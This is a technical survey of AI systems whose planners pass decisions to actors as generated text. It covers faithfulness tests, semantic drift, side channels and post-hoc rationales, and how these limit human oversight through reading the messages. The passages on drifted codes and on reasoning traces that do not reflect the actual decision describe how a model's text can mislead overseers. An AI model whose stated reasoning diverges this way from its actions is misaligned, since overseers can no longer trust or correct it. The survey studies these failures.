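# Agents that plan or act through natural-language bottlenecks

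## What a text bottleneck is and the conditions it must meet

A text bottleneck is a point in an AI system where information has to pass as generated text before the next part can use it. One part, the planner, receives an input, such as a camera image, the state of a game or a question, and writes text about it. Another part, the actor, reads this text, called the message, and produces an action, or a label if the system is a classifier. The message can be an instruction, an image caption, a stretch of reasoning or program code. Terms vary between papers. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021), for example, uses "instructor" and "executor" for planner and actor, and "latent language policy" for an agent made up of the two.

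Building systems this way is practical because large language models already hold a lot of knowledge in verbal form, and text is a convenient interface between modules that different people trained on different data. It can also help with oversight. If everything that decides the action has to pass through a sentence, a person can read the sentence and learn what the system is about to do, perhaps early enough to stop it. This benefit depends on that condition being met, because an agent can write sensible text and still act on something else.

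### A red block and a blue block

Suppose a robot arm stands at a table with one red and one blue block. One coin toss decides which block is on the left, and another decides which colour the user wants. Only the planner receives the user's request. It writes "pick up the red block" or "pick up the blue block", and the actor then moves the arm left or right.

An actor that receives only this message picks the right block half the time, because the message, though true and clear, gives the block's colour but not its side, which the arm needs. If the actor also has a camera, it can succeed every time by finding the side of that colour in the image. If a person in view of the camera points at the wanted block, the actor can still succeed every time, but it no longer needs the message and may rely on either the message or the pointing.

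A text bottleneck is strict if the message is the actor's only information about the situation, and partial if the actor also has its own view. With a strict bottleneck, a robot arm doesn't have to guess which of two blocks to pick up, because the planner can write "pick up the block on the left." But the planner must put into words everything the action depends on, which is easy for two blocks and much harder for the angle of a grasp.

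The table shows how often the arm picks the wanted block in each case, and what happens when someone swaps the message for its opposite (blue for red, right for left) before the actor reads it.

| What the actor goes by | Success, original message | Success, swapped message |
|---|---|---|
| Message naming a colour, no camera | 50% | 50% |
| Message naming a side, no camera | 100% | 0% |
| Message naming a colour, plus camera | 100% | 0% |
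| Camera showing a pointing person, message ignored | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary success rates do not distinguish the actor that obeys the message from the actor that follows the finger. The swap does.

Robot data contain cases like that of the pointing person, where a model can often choose the right action without the words. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction to robot or vehicle actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) requires a VLA to generate the control commands directly, which excludes planners that only select from a list of preset skills. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLA with the instruction masked, so it had only the image, and tested it on LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. In three suites, each scene goes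 with a single task, and the image-only model succeeded in 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of trials, compared with 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% for the model that also had the instruction. In the fourth suite, Goal, the same bowls, stove and drawer can go with several tasks, and the image-only model succeeded in only 9.8% of trials, compared with 97.4% for the full model. The text in this experiment is a human's instruction rather than a planner's message, and the results don't show that the full model ignores it. But because the image alone was enough for high scores in three suites, a high score is weak evidence that a model uses the text.

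The mathematics behind this is short. Let ℓ be the instruction, v the image and a the action, and let H stand for entropy, the uncertainty that remains, in bits. The information that instruction and action share, for a given image, has a ceiling:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

With two blocks, H(ℓ | v) is one bit when nobody is pointing and zero when the person points to one of them. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) shows that if H(ℓ | v) is no larger than some small ε, the best policy that never reads the instruction has a loss at most ε worse than the best policy that does, and it is the simpler of the two. The training loss therefore barely penalises ignoring the words. Lian and colleagues go further and conclude that the bound prevents a model from learning any dependence on the words beyond what the image already supplies, which seems too strong because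 a policy that obeys the words fits such data equally well. The cue can also be much subtler than a pointing finger. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) identifies shifts in camera position, background changes and differences in task setup, all of which can easily enter demonstrations by accident.

### Three factorisations

Write o for the observation, z for the message and a for the action. Three formulas then describe how text and action can hang together:

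- Strict bottleneck: p(z|o) p(a|z). The planner writes z on the basis of o, and the actor chooses a on the basis of z alone.
- Partial bottleneck: p(z|o) p(a|z,o). The actor chooses a on the basis of the message and the observation.
- Explanation after the decision: p(a|o) p(z|a,o). The system settles the action from the observation and then writes text to go with it.

The notation is slightly imprecise for partial bottlenecks, because the actor often observes less than the planner. For example, the camera over the blocks shows the actor the table but not what the user wants.

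By the chain rule of probability, the formulas for a partial bottleneck and for an explanation written after the decision both factor the same joint distribution p(a,z|o). We therefore cannot tell from a log of observations, messages and actions, however long, whether the text came before or after the decision. A log could refute the strict formula, however, because that formula requires the action to be independent of the observation given the message.

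Existing systems come close to each form. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) describes a strict bottleneck inside a language model, which must answer from its own written reasoning without seeing the question. Jacob and colleagues use a strict actor in a simplified signalling game and a partial one in a full strategy game, where the actor also receives the game state. Many current robot and driving models are partial. Text that a model writes before acting or answering is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and a reasoning VLA writes one before it produces an action. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) describes this process in two stages. A vision-language model first reads the observation and the instruction and writes the trace. An action module then decodes the movement from the observation, the instruction and the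 trace together, so the trace can steer the movement but is not its only input.

The after-the-decision formula may be more accurate for some driving models. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that removing the written rationale, while keeping the camera images and the vehicle's recent motion, left the planned trajectory almost unchanged. It concludes that the language is produced in parallel with the trajectory, not upstream of it. Parallel production is p(a|o) p(z|o), a special case of the after-the-decision formula in which the text does not depend on the chosen action.

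The form can also change from task to task within one model. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) sorted the behaviour of language models into causal structures, and *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to reasoning models. Their "causal chain" corresponds to the strict formula and their "full connection" to the partial one. In their "common cause" structure, the instruction drives both the reasoning text and the answer, and the text has no effect on the answer. GPT-4 depended on its written steps for multiplication but not for addition. Putting random content into those steps lowered its accuracy from 81.6% to 4.0% on multiplication, but only from 99.8% to 99.4% on addition. Hinting at a wrong answer in the instruction lowered its addition accuracy to 82.6%.

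*The Consciousness Prior* (Bengio, 2017) is one source of the idea that a small set of variables that can be put into words should guide action. In Bengio's proposal, an attention mechanism picks a handful of elements from a very large internal representation of the situation. These elements make up a low-dimensional "conscious state", which should be enough to form a useful statement about the world or to "usefully condition an action or policy". Another network then turns the conscious state into a sentence, and Bengio expects this step to lose information. The action depends on the conscious state, which the sentence only reports, whereas a text bottleneck makes the action depend on the sentence itself. Bengio's 2019 revision ties the proposal to global workspace theory, an account from cognitive neuroscience in which a bottleneck admits a few items and broadcasts them to the rest of the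 brain. The paper is a theoretical proposal without experiments, and it recommends that the first tests use no language input.

### Faithfulness as a matter of intervention

Since logs cannot settle whether a text produced an action or merely accompanied it, a useful definition has to involve an intervention, a deliberate change to one variable while everything else stays as it was. Causal notation writes do(z = z′) for the act of setting the message to z′ regardless of what the planner would have written. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, a study of driving models, define a mechanistically faithful trace this way. For a trace with a single stage their condition reduces to

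p(a | do(z = z′), o) = p(a | z′)

The left side is the distribution of actions in situation o after someone has overwritten the message. The right side does not contain o, so the action must depend only on the new message. If someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the trajectory has to turn right, even though the original scene implied staying in lane. The traces in the study have several stages (a description of the scene, a justification, a manoeuvre), and the condition applies to each of them, so if someone changes one stage, all the later ones must follow from the new version.

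Taken literally, this requirement also rules out harmless partial bottlenecks. The block actor with a camera needs o to find the red block, so its movement depends on o whatever the message is. A more workable requirement for such designs is that the message must determine the choice it is meant to settle. If "red" is changed to "blue" in the message, the arm must go to the blue block, wherever it is.

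Faithfulness is easy to confuse with functionality and with agreement between text and action. Foutter and colleagues call a trace functional if writing it improves performance, and a model may well drive better after writing a trace that does not reflect how it chose the action. Agreement is weaker than faithfulness. A faithful trace must agree with the action, but a policy can compute its action by a path that bypasses the trace and still write a trace that agrees, as the finger-following actor does whenever the finger and the message point to the same block. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. It warns about explanations with high plausibility and low faithfulness, using the example of a judge who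 mistakes a convincing explanation of a recidivism prediction for the model's actual reasoning.

### The three conditions

For a person to rely on the message, the information that determines the action must pass only through the text, the words must keep their ordinary meaning, and a reader must be able to predict the action from them. A system can meet one of these conditions and fail another, so each needs its own test.

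The only-path condition fails when information reaches the action through a side channel, which is any route other than the ordinary meaning of the message. The camera that shows a pointing person is a side channel, and a vector of numbers that the planner sends along with its sentence would be another. Overwriting the message is the natural way to test for side channels, and strict wiring is the natural remedy.

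Strict wiring does not protect the meaning of the words. Suppose the actor without a camera, which is right half the time, is trained together with the planner on a reward for picking the wanted block. The planner can come to write "red" whenever the wanted block is on the left and "blue" whenever it is on the right, while the actor learns to reach left on "red" and right on "blue". Success rises from 50% to 100%. All the information still passes through the text, and overwriting the text changes the action every time, but the text names the wrong colour in half of all cases. This is semantic drift, a change during training in which messages come to be used in ways that conflict with their ordinary meaning. The reward does not discourage it, because it depends on the situation and the action but not on the wording. One protection is to use frozen modules, which are pretrained models whose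 weights stay unchanged when they are combined with others. *Socratic Models* (2022) does this by having several pretrained models exchange language without further training. A frozen actor cannot learn a private code, although a planner still in training could find odd phrasings that the actor happens to respond to.

Predictability, or simulatability, is how well an observer can tell from the text what the system will do. With the drifted code, an observer who sees the table and reads "pick up the red block" predicts the wrong side half the time. With the finger-following actor, the same observer is right every time, as long as the planner and the pointing person agree. Predictability also depends on what else the observer can see, since someone who reads an honest message without seeing the table learns the colour but not the side. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) accounts for this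 by comparing an observer who has the input and the explanation with one who has only the input, and counting only the difference. By that measure, the message adds nothing when the observer can see the finger. The method also corrects for explanations that simply reveal the output. That correction suits explanations of a decision already made, but it does not directly apply to a text bottleneck, where the message is meant to reveal the action in advance.

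## Classifiers and policies whose only task-specific parameter is a sentence

A model usually stores what it has learned about a task in numerical weights, which nobody can read. *Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) replaced the task-specific weights with an English sentence. The aim was to improve few-shot learning, where a model gets only a handful of examples of a new task and can easily fit accidental patterns in them. Searching among short sentences makes this less likely because they can express "left of the circle" more easily than a rule about the average colour saturation of five particular pixels, so the search favours the kind of rules people find useful.

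### How a model learns a task by choosing a sentence

Suppose a learner sees four images, each with a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and has to decide whether a fifth image fits the same pattern. Nobody tells it the pattern, but it has trained on thousands of similar tasks that came with descriptions.

Training starts with an interpreter f(x; η, w), a network with weights η that takes an image x and a sentence w and outputs the probability that the sentence fits the image. Let i count the tasks and j the examples within a task, and let L be the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels y. Training then looks for

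η* = arg min_η Σᵢⱼ L( f(xᵢⱼ; η, wᵢ), yᵢⱼ )

All tasks share η, and only the sentence w differs between them. The same data also train a proposal model q with weights λ, which goes from examples to a sentence, much like a captioning model that describes four pictures at once:

λ* = arg max_λ Σᵢ log q( wᵢ | xᵢ₁, yᵢ₁, …, xᵢₙ, yᵢₙ; λ )

For a new task without a description, q proposes K candidate sentences. The interpreter, whose weights no longer change, tries each candidate on the examples, and the method keeps the one with the lowest loss:

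ŵ = arg min_{w ∈ {w₁, …, w_K}} Σⱼ L( f(xⱼ; η*, w), yⱼ )

The prediction for the fifth image x′ is f(x′; η*, ŵ).

The proposal model is the planner here, and the interpreter is the actor. To label the fifth image, the interpreter receives the image itself and the sentence ŵ, which is its only information about the other four. The bottleneck is therefore strict for the four examples but partial for the image being labeled.

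### Shapes, strings and buried treasure

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task, including image classification and string editing. The images came from ShapeWorld, which generates scenes of coloured shapes. There were 9,000 training tasks and 1,000 test tasks, and the fifth image fitted the pattern in half of them. In string editing, the learner saw five words before and after a hidden edit, such as replacing every "o" with "un", and had to apply the same edit to a sixth word. Crowd workers had described the edits for 3,000 training tasks.

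One baseline, multitask learning, fits a vector of numbers to each task instead of a sentence. A second, meta-learning, predicts directly from the examples; for images, it compares the new image with the average of the four examples. The third is the same as the second, except that it also learns to predict the descriptions during training, and this ability is not used afterward.

| Method | Images, % correct | Strings, % exactly right |
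|---|---|---|
| Multitask learning | 59 | 50 |
| Meta-learning | 64 | 62 |
| Meta-learning that also predicts descriptions in training | 64 | 59 |
| Latent language, inferred sentence | 70 | 76 |
| Latent language, true description | 78 | not in the test results |

Guessing would score 50% on the images, and copying the word unchanged scores 18% on the strings. Latent language also led on image validation tasks with patterns absent from training, scoring 72% compared with 62% for meta-learning and 49% for multitask learning.

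On the string-editing validation tasks, the method got 80% right when it drew 100 candidate sentences and 66% when it drew only one. Meta-learning also got 66%, so the method's lead came from checking candidate sentences against the examples, not simply from using a sentence as an intermediate step.

In the third experiment, the interpreter is a policy that chooses actions. An agent walks across a map, avoids water and digs for treasure, which always lies at the same offset from some landmark, such as one square to the right of the triangle. The agent doesn't know the landmark or the offset. It trains on 250 described tasks with expert demonstrations and is tested on 50 others. At the start of a new task, q has no data from that task, so it just produces plausible instructions. The agent tries 100 of them over 1,000 episodes and keeps the one that earned the most reward.

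The published results are learning curves with a maximum reward of 3. Reward stays low while the agent tries out instructions, jumps above the multitask baseline as soon as the agent settles on one, and rises further with fine-tuning. The last rise can't be attributed to the sentence alone, because fine-tuning also adapts the policy itself to the task. *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (2024) later returned to policies that follow generated rules.

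### Right answers from wrong sentences

On the ShapeWorld images, Andreas and colleagues found that the inferred sentences rarely matched the true descriptions, although most labels were correct. Some mismatches are harmless because the two sentences mean the same thing, as with "a green cross is to the right of a white ellipse" and "a white ellipse is to the left of a green cross". Others are errors. In one task the true description was "a red ellipse is to the right of an ellipse", but the model inferred "a red shape is to the right of a red semicircle" and still labelled the test image correctly. With only two possible labels, a wrong sentence will often produce the correct one by chance.

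The examples may be part of the reason. All four images fit the pattern, so a sentence that is too broad does not increase the loss, and only a low probability under the proposal model counts against it. In the treasure hunt, a wrong instruction makes the agent dig in the wrong place, which lowers its reward. The inferred sentences look much better there. In all six examples in the paper, which Andreas and colleagues did not hand-pick, the inferred instruction agrees with the human one. The instructions also use a vocabulary of only 74 words, which makes agreement easier.

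The string tasks show a different problem. A reader can work out exactly what a sentence implies, but the interpreter sometimes produces something else, so a reader who trusts the sentence will predict the wrong output. For one task the model chose "change last to m u if consonant". Taken literally, this turns "prompters" into "promptermu", but the interpreter produced "promptemu", which was correct because the true rule replaces the last two letters. In another task the model chose the right rule, "change all o to u n", but the interpreter turned "regulation" into "regulatinun" instead of "regulatiunn".

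In both cases the interpreter received only the word and the sentence. The sentence therefore determined the output, but through the meaning that the weights η* gave it, which only partly overlaps with its English meaning. The selection step doesn't correct this, because it chooses a sentence by what the interpreter does with it. It will choose a misleading sentence that leads the interpreter to the right output over an accurate one that leads it to a wrong output. This is not semantic drift in the usual sense, since the interpreter learned from descriptions of known tasks and then stayed fixed.

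The scores roughly separate errors in interpreting a description from errors in inferring it. On the image tasks, the interpreter was 78% accurate with the true description, so it failed on 22% of tasks even with the right words. Accuracy fell another 8 points when the model had to infer the description. In string editing, the model did better on validation tasks with its own sentences (80%) than with human ones (75%). Andreas and colleagues point out that the crowd workers sometimes wrote things like "I have no idea". The model was also tested with regular expressions, a formal notation for text patterns, for which the true rule was always correct. It scored 88% with the true rule and 76% with the one it inferred.

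### Would the descriptions help without a bottleneck?

Latent language uses descriptions both as extra training data, which can teach a network to notice shape, colour and position, and as a channel that the prediction must pass through. The extra data alone might explain the gains. The third baseline in the table was meant to test this explanation and seemed to rule it out, because predicting descriptions during training did not improve results on the image tests and lowered the score on strings by 3 points.

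Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, found a fault in that baseline. It used separate encoders for the example images and the new image, and only the example encoder learned to predict language, so the other could overfit. This is hard to notice in the 2017 paper because its formula uses the same symbol for both encoders. Even so, the baseline's validation score on unfamiliar patterns was 69%, compared with 62% for plain meta-learning, which was a hint that the extra supervision was useful.

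Mu and colleagues built a version with a single shared encoder, called language-shaped learning. It averages the encoded examples of a class into a prototype and labels a new image by its similarity to the prototype. During training, a small language model must also be able to reproduce the class description from the prototype. The training objective adds the two losses,

L_classification + λ L_language

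where λ, unrelated to the weights of q above, sets how much the descriptions count. At test time the language model is gone, and no sentence plays any part in the prediction.

On a recreated ShapeWorld, plain meta-learning scored 60.6%, latent language 66.6%, and language-shaped learning, which has no bottleneck, 67.3%. The confidence intervals of the last two, about one point either way, overlap, so the experiment does not show that removing the bottleneck helps, only that a model without one can get the whole benefit. The same pattern held when Mu and colleagues trained two other image networks from scratch. Latent language and the baseline both scored 3 to 4 points lower than in 2017, probably because of the new implementation and data.

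The bottleneck lowered accuracy on photographs of birds. The model saw one photo of each of five unfamiliar species and had to assign new photos to them. With 20 descriptions per training species, meta-learning scored 58.0%, language-shaped learning 61.2% and latent language 54.0%. Latent language had to generate a description of each new species, and with so little text to learn from, it often got colours or beaks wrong. Such a mistake leads directly to a wrong label if the classifier uses only the description.

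The objection holds for image classification, where accuracy is no reason to prefer a bottleneck. The remaining reason is that a person can read the sentence, since language-shaped learning produces nothing to read. This helps only if the sentence is informative, and the ShapeWorld sentences often were not. It is less clear whether the objection holds for string editing and the treasure hunt, which Mu and colleagues did not rerun. Latent language led in string editing because it tested 100 candidate rules, and language-shaped learning has no comparable step. In the treasure hunt, the agent starts with no examples to average, and sentences are useful because they give it sensible things to try.

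### Scores and captions in place of the input

Later text-bottleneck classifiers aim mainly for legibility, and they hide the input from the final predictor. Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, introduced Text Bottleneck Models, in which GPT-4 generates up to 30 concepts for a dataset and scores every text on each of them. For restaurant reviews, "Menu Variety" is +1 for a wide variety, −1 for a low one and 0 if the review is unclear or doesn't mention it. The system starts with no concepts, finds texts it misclassifies, and prompts GPT-4 for a concept that would tell them apart. For example, a three-star and a five-star review that both praise the food and the atmosphere get the same scores until GPT-4 adds "Menu Variety".

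The final predictor is a weighted sum of these scores and does not use the review itself. Three-valued scores can also carry less hidden information than the probabilities that some other concept models pass on.

The loss in accuracy varies a lot with the task. On three sentiment datasets the average accuracy was 89.6%, against 90.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. On six other datasets it was 74.5% against 82.3%, and on fake news 75.5% against 95.0%. Most test sets had only 250 texts, so chance could explain a gap of a point or two, but not one of nearly twenty. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) attributes these small samples to the several GPT-4 queries that each text requires. Ludan and colleagues suggest that a weighted sum suits sentiment, where good food and a good atmosphere count separately, but not fake news, where the truth of a claim may depend on when someone made it.

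Some scores are not meaningful even when the text is hidden from the predictor. When Ludan and colleagues inspected the concepts, they judged that 15% leaked the label by simply asking GPT-4 to do the classification. The weighted sum then passes on a judgement as opaque as before. Some scores also measure less than the concept's name suggests. For restaurant reviews, the median correlation between GPT-4's scores and crowd workers' scores was 0.81, but for fake news it was only 0.32. GPT-4 scored one of the fake-news concepts, "Fact Checking", without access to any outside source.

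*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) removes the most obvious leak, class names in the captions. A frozen vision-language model writes several captions for an image, and a filter replaces class names and broader category terms with a phrase such as "the object". A text classifier then predicts the label from the captions alone, with no direct access to the pixels. But a captioner that recognises a species could still describe its typical plumage from memory, regardless of what the photo shows.

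Accuracy was 93.7% on food photos, slightly above the best image-based system in the comparison (92.6%), but 84.2% on flowers, where the best image-based system reached 99.2%. How much of the flower gap the bottleneck causes is unclear, because no image-based system in the comparison uses the same vision model without captions. The classifier responds to the words as a reader would expect. Inserting a phrase typical of the correct class raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the 20 classes with the most errors.

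*Explanation Bottleneck Models*, by Yamaguchi and Nishida, describes a system that writes an explanation of an image and predicts the label from it. According to Cagliyan and colleagues, the classifier also receives image features, so the bottleneck is only partial, despite the name. The system scored 81.0% on birds, compared with 76.9% for captions alone, but on the large ImageNet collection it scored 67.8%, compared with 73.9% for captions alone.

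### Predicting a student's answers from a summary

The cleanest measurement of how much a bottleneck reduces predictive accuracy comes from an education study that ran the same language models with and without one. In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025), one model, the encoder, read a student's past answers and wrote a summary of what the student knows. A second model, the decoder, saw only this summary and a new question, and predicted whether the student would answer it correctly. In the direct condition, a single model predicted from the full list of answers. One dataset contains simulated students with known skills and misconceptions, and another, Eedi, real students.

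Berthon and van der Schaar conclude that accuracy with the bottleneck is typically within 2% of that of direct prediction and often exceeds it. The table covers four of their seven models and also gives the AUC where available. The AUC is the probability that a model rates a question the student got right above one the student got wrong, so it does not depend on the model's threshold between "yes" and "no".

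| Students | Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, summary | AUC, direct | AUC, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Gemma 3 12B | 63% | 79% | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Simulated | Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 78% | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Simulated | GPT-4o | 85% | 80% | – | – |
| Simulated | GPT-5 | 87% | 87% | – | – |
| Eedi | Gemma 3 12B | 58% | 62% | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Eedi | Gemma 3 27B | 67% | 65% | 0.76 | 0.67 |
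| Eedi | GPT-4o | 66% | 66% | – | – |
| Eedi | GPT-5 | 71% | 68% | – | – |

Google's open Gemma models seem to gain about 16 points of accuracy on simulated students, but their AUC falls by about 10. With the full history, they ranked the questions almost perfectly but set the threshold for predicting a correct answer in the wrong place. The summary moved the threshold but lost information, so the bottleneck harms these models' predictions more than their accuracy suggests. Accuracy is also a poor guide on Eedi because students there answer about 68% of questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would be as accurate as GPT-5 with a summary.

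Most of the accuracy loss comes from writing the summary rather than reading it. Given a perfect summary of a simulated student, GPT-4o predicted 98% of answers correctly. When Berthon and van der Schaar paired GPT-4o with weaker models, each pair did better with GPT-4o as the writer than as the reader. The gap to direct prediction also narrowed as the length limit on the summary rose. For one Eedi student, predictions from a 128-token summary (tokens are word pieces) were wrong on two of four test questions, while predictions from 256- and 512-token summaries were right on all four.

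The encoder can also learn to write better summaries. Berthon and van der Schaar trained an encoder with reinforcement learning, using the accuracy of a frozen decoder as the reward. For students with three or more misconceptions, accuracy rose from 74% to 82%. The summaries also came closer to the students' true skills, as scored by a language model, but the share of misconceptions they identified did not change significantly. In a separate run, a reward for using the word "misconception" raised the share of summaries containing it from under 80% to over 95%, but this figure does not measure whether the misconceptions they named were real.

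## Agents that write an instruction and then carry it out

In the treasure hunt, the agent chose one instruction and kept it for the whole task. Longer tasks, such as winning a strategy game or cleaning a kitchen, need a series of instructions, each suited to the current situation. A two-level agent produces them in a loop. The planner receives the observation o and samples a message m from a distribution I(m | o). The actor then samples actions from E(a | m, o), usually for several steps, until the planner sends another message. Because the actor also receives o, the bottleneck is partial, and the message may determine much or little of what the actor does.

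### A strategy game played by commander and operator

In *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019) built such an agent for MiniRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. A player gathers resources, constructs buildings, trains an army and attacks an opponent on a random map, but sees only the areas near its own units. The seven unit types counter one another roughly as in rock-paper-scissors, so choosing the right army matters more than controlling it skilfully.

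To get training data, Hu and colleagues had pairs of people play against rule-based opponents. Both people saw the same game state, but one could only type orders in free text, while the other controlled the units. The second person's job was to carry out the orders rather than to win. The 5,392 games yielded 76,045 instructions paired with their executions. An average game lasted 16 minutes and contained 14 instructions, each of which led to about seven low-level actions. Most instructions occur only once, and some are quite intricate, such as "Send all but 1 peasant to mine".

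The planner and the actor each learned to imitate the person in their role. The planner scores a fixed set of the 500 most frequent human instructions and picks one instead of composing its own. A separate classifier decides at each step whether a new instruction is due. The actor receives the game state and the five most recent instructions, because an older order such as "keep scouting" may still apply to some units. For each unit, it chooses one of seven types of action and then a target.

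The comparison policy has no planner and uses no language. It learned to copy the human actions directly from the game state. The table shows how the two-level agent performed against it when the actor received the instruction in different ways. In the first row, the comparison policy plays against itself.

| How the actor encodes the instruction | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 41.2% | 40.7% | 18.1% |
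| One arbitrary code per instruction | 49.6% | 37.9% | 12.5% |
| Words without their order | 54.2% | 33.9% | 11.9% |
| Words in order | 57.9% | 30.5% | 11.7% |

About half of the gain appears even when each instruction is just a code with no internal structure. The other half comes from the words, which let the actor apply what it learned from one instruction to similar ones. Having more instructions to choose from also helped when the planner could use the words, raising its win rate from 47.8% with 50 instructions to 57.9% with 500. A planner that treated instructions as arbitrary codes did best with 250 and worse with 500.

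The gain may not come from passing the decision through a sentence. The two-level agent learned from 76,045 instructions that the comparison policy never saw, which is the same confound that Mu and colleagues found in the image experiments. No version of the MiniRTS agent trains on the instructions and then plays without them. Hu and colleagues also noticed that the actor sometimes acts without an instruction, partly because some of the human players did so and partly because it had not fully learned that actions should depend on instructions. The planner sometimes orders an attack with a unit that the player doesn't have, and a reader learns little from such an order about what will happen next. These problems arise under pure imitation; joint reinforcement learning can also change what the instructions mean.

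### How much of an action fits into the message

A choice among 500 instructions carries at most

log₂ 500 ≈ 9.0 bits

Jacob and colleagues put the number of joint actions, meaning one action for every unit at once, at up to 10²⁴ in a single turn. Singling out one of them takes

log₂ 10²⁴ = 24 × log₂ 10 ≈ 79.7 bits

The newest message can therefore supply at most 9 of these 80 bits. The other 71 must come from elsewhere, mostly the actor's own view of the game. Counting all five instructions that the actor remembers raises the limit to 45 bits, which is still too few, and the actor has to rely on the same five for many turns.

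These figures are upper limits on the information in actual play. The menu reaches 9 bits only if the planner uses all 500 instructions equally often and the actor responds differently to each. The 80 bits count every possible combination of actions, including ones no player would choose. The actor's predictions of human actions give a rough estimate of how much information the instructions carry in practice. The average negative log-likelihood of those actions was 3.15 without instructions and 2.88 with them. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, knowing the instructions reduced it by about 0.4 bits per recorded moment. The estimate depends on how well both networks learned, and at many of those moments the players may have just let their units carry on.

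A small number of bits can still include the ones a reader cares about. For example, whether an army attacks or retreats is a single bit, and an instruction can specify it without specifying any soldier's route.

In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) divided the work similarly in a simulated world of coloured objects. Their planner chooses from 80 instructions, or 240 in a more varied version, and the actor makes five pushes per instruction. In the simplest version, each push moves one of five objects in one of eight directions. Specifying five pushes can therefore take up to 5 × log₂ 40 ≈ 26.6 bits, while the instruction carries at most log₂ 80 ≈ 6.3 bits.

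This actor learned first, without the planner. It earned a reward whenever a checking function found that the objects matched the instruction. Successes were rare at the start, so the actor also learned from failures. If its pushes left a cyan ball behind a green sphere, the attempt counted as a success for an instruction asking for that arrangement. The planner then learned by trial and error which instructions led to a reward on the larger task. The actor stayed frozen during this stage, so its responses to instructions could not drift.

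The two-level agent solved all three tasks in the main comparison, one of which was ordering the objects by colour. A single-level learner solved two, and two other hierarchical methods solved none. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because the other methods had no instructions to learn from. In a second experiment, which is more informative about text, Jiang and colleagues replaced each instruction with a vector from which a decoder could recover the sentence without error, so the actor received the same information in another form. The actor completed 5.8 held-out instructions per episode with these vectors and 21.5 with words. In a harder test, the word "red" never appeared in the first half of a training instruction but always did in the test instructions, and the actor completed 0.8 with vectors and 8.1 with words. The capacity of a message in bits is therefore a poor guide to how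 useful it is to the actor.

### A bottleneck for the goal but not for the scene

Let g be the user's goal, o the scene, m the message and a the action. An actor p(a | m, o) observes the scene directly but learns the goal from the message, so the message is a bottleneck only for the goal. An actor p(a | m, g, o) receives both directly, so the message is a bottleneck for neither. Only a strict actor, p(a | m), depends on the message for both.

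Jiang and colleagues' actor is a clear case of the first form, because it receives no information about the larger arrangement the planner is working towards. MiniRTS is harder to classify because the goal is always to win, so there is no changing goal to withhold from the actor. The actor can also learn winning habits from the human games without any instruction.

A goal bottleneck may be good enough for someone who wants to know what a robot will do. They don't need the angle of every joint, but they do need to know whether the robot is about to pick up the plate or the knife. However, the goal must not be obvious from the scene, as it is in three of the LIBERO suites, where withholding the user's request would hide very little.

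Recent robot systems differ in whether the same model writes the instruction and carries it out. *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding et al., 2024) describes a model that writes a short arm motion, such as "move arm forward", before each action. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter et al., 2025) uses two models. The first turns an open-ended request, such as one for a vegetarian sandwich, into short commands like "pick up one slice of bread", and the second, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, carries them out. *π0.5* (Black, Brown et al., 2025) uses a single network for both roles. It turns "clean the bedroom" into subtasks such as "pick up pillow" and then generates the movements. *τ0-VLA* (2026) follows the same pattern, with a planner that keeps a memory of the work so far and can use extra computation before choosing a subtask.

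| System | Message | Actor's own view | Does the actor also receive the user's request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-H | Arm motion | Camera image | Yes |
| Hi Robot | Short command | Camera images, joint and gripper positions | No |
| π0.5 | Subtask | Three of the robot's four cameras, state of the robot's body | No, according to its stated design |
| τ0-VLA | Subtask | Several camera views, state of the robot's body | No |

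In all four systems the actor sees the scene, so the message is not a strict bottleneck. It is a bottleneck for the goal in Hi Robot, π0.5 and τ0-VLA, where the actor gets the goal only through the message, but not in RT-H.

The entry for π0.5 needs some explanation, because one network plays both roles and could easily pass the request along. Black and colleagues write the joint distribution of the action a and the subtask m, given the observation o and the request ℓ, as

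π(a, m | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, m) π(m | o, ℓ)

They add that the action distribution depends only on the subtask and not on the request. But their training loss lists ℓ among the inputs to the "action expert", the smaller network that generates the movements, and this expert attends to whatever text is in the prompt. The natural reading is that the subtask replaces the request in the prompt when the model generates actions, as it does in Hi Robot. The paper reports no test of this, such as changing the request while keeping the subtask fixed.

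π0.5 matters beyond its own results because many later systems start from it. According to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), both of the top entries in the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, a contest in simulated housework, were built on π0.5. Its own 2026 entry still uses that architecture for most tasks but hands 14 of them to an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, which could solve some tasks that the trained policy could not.

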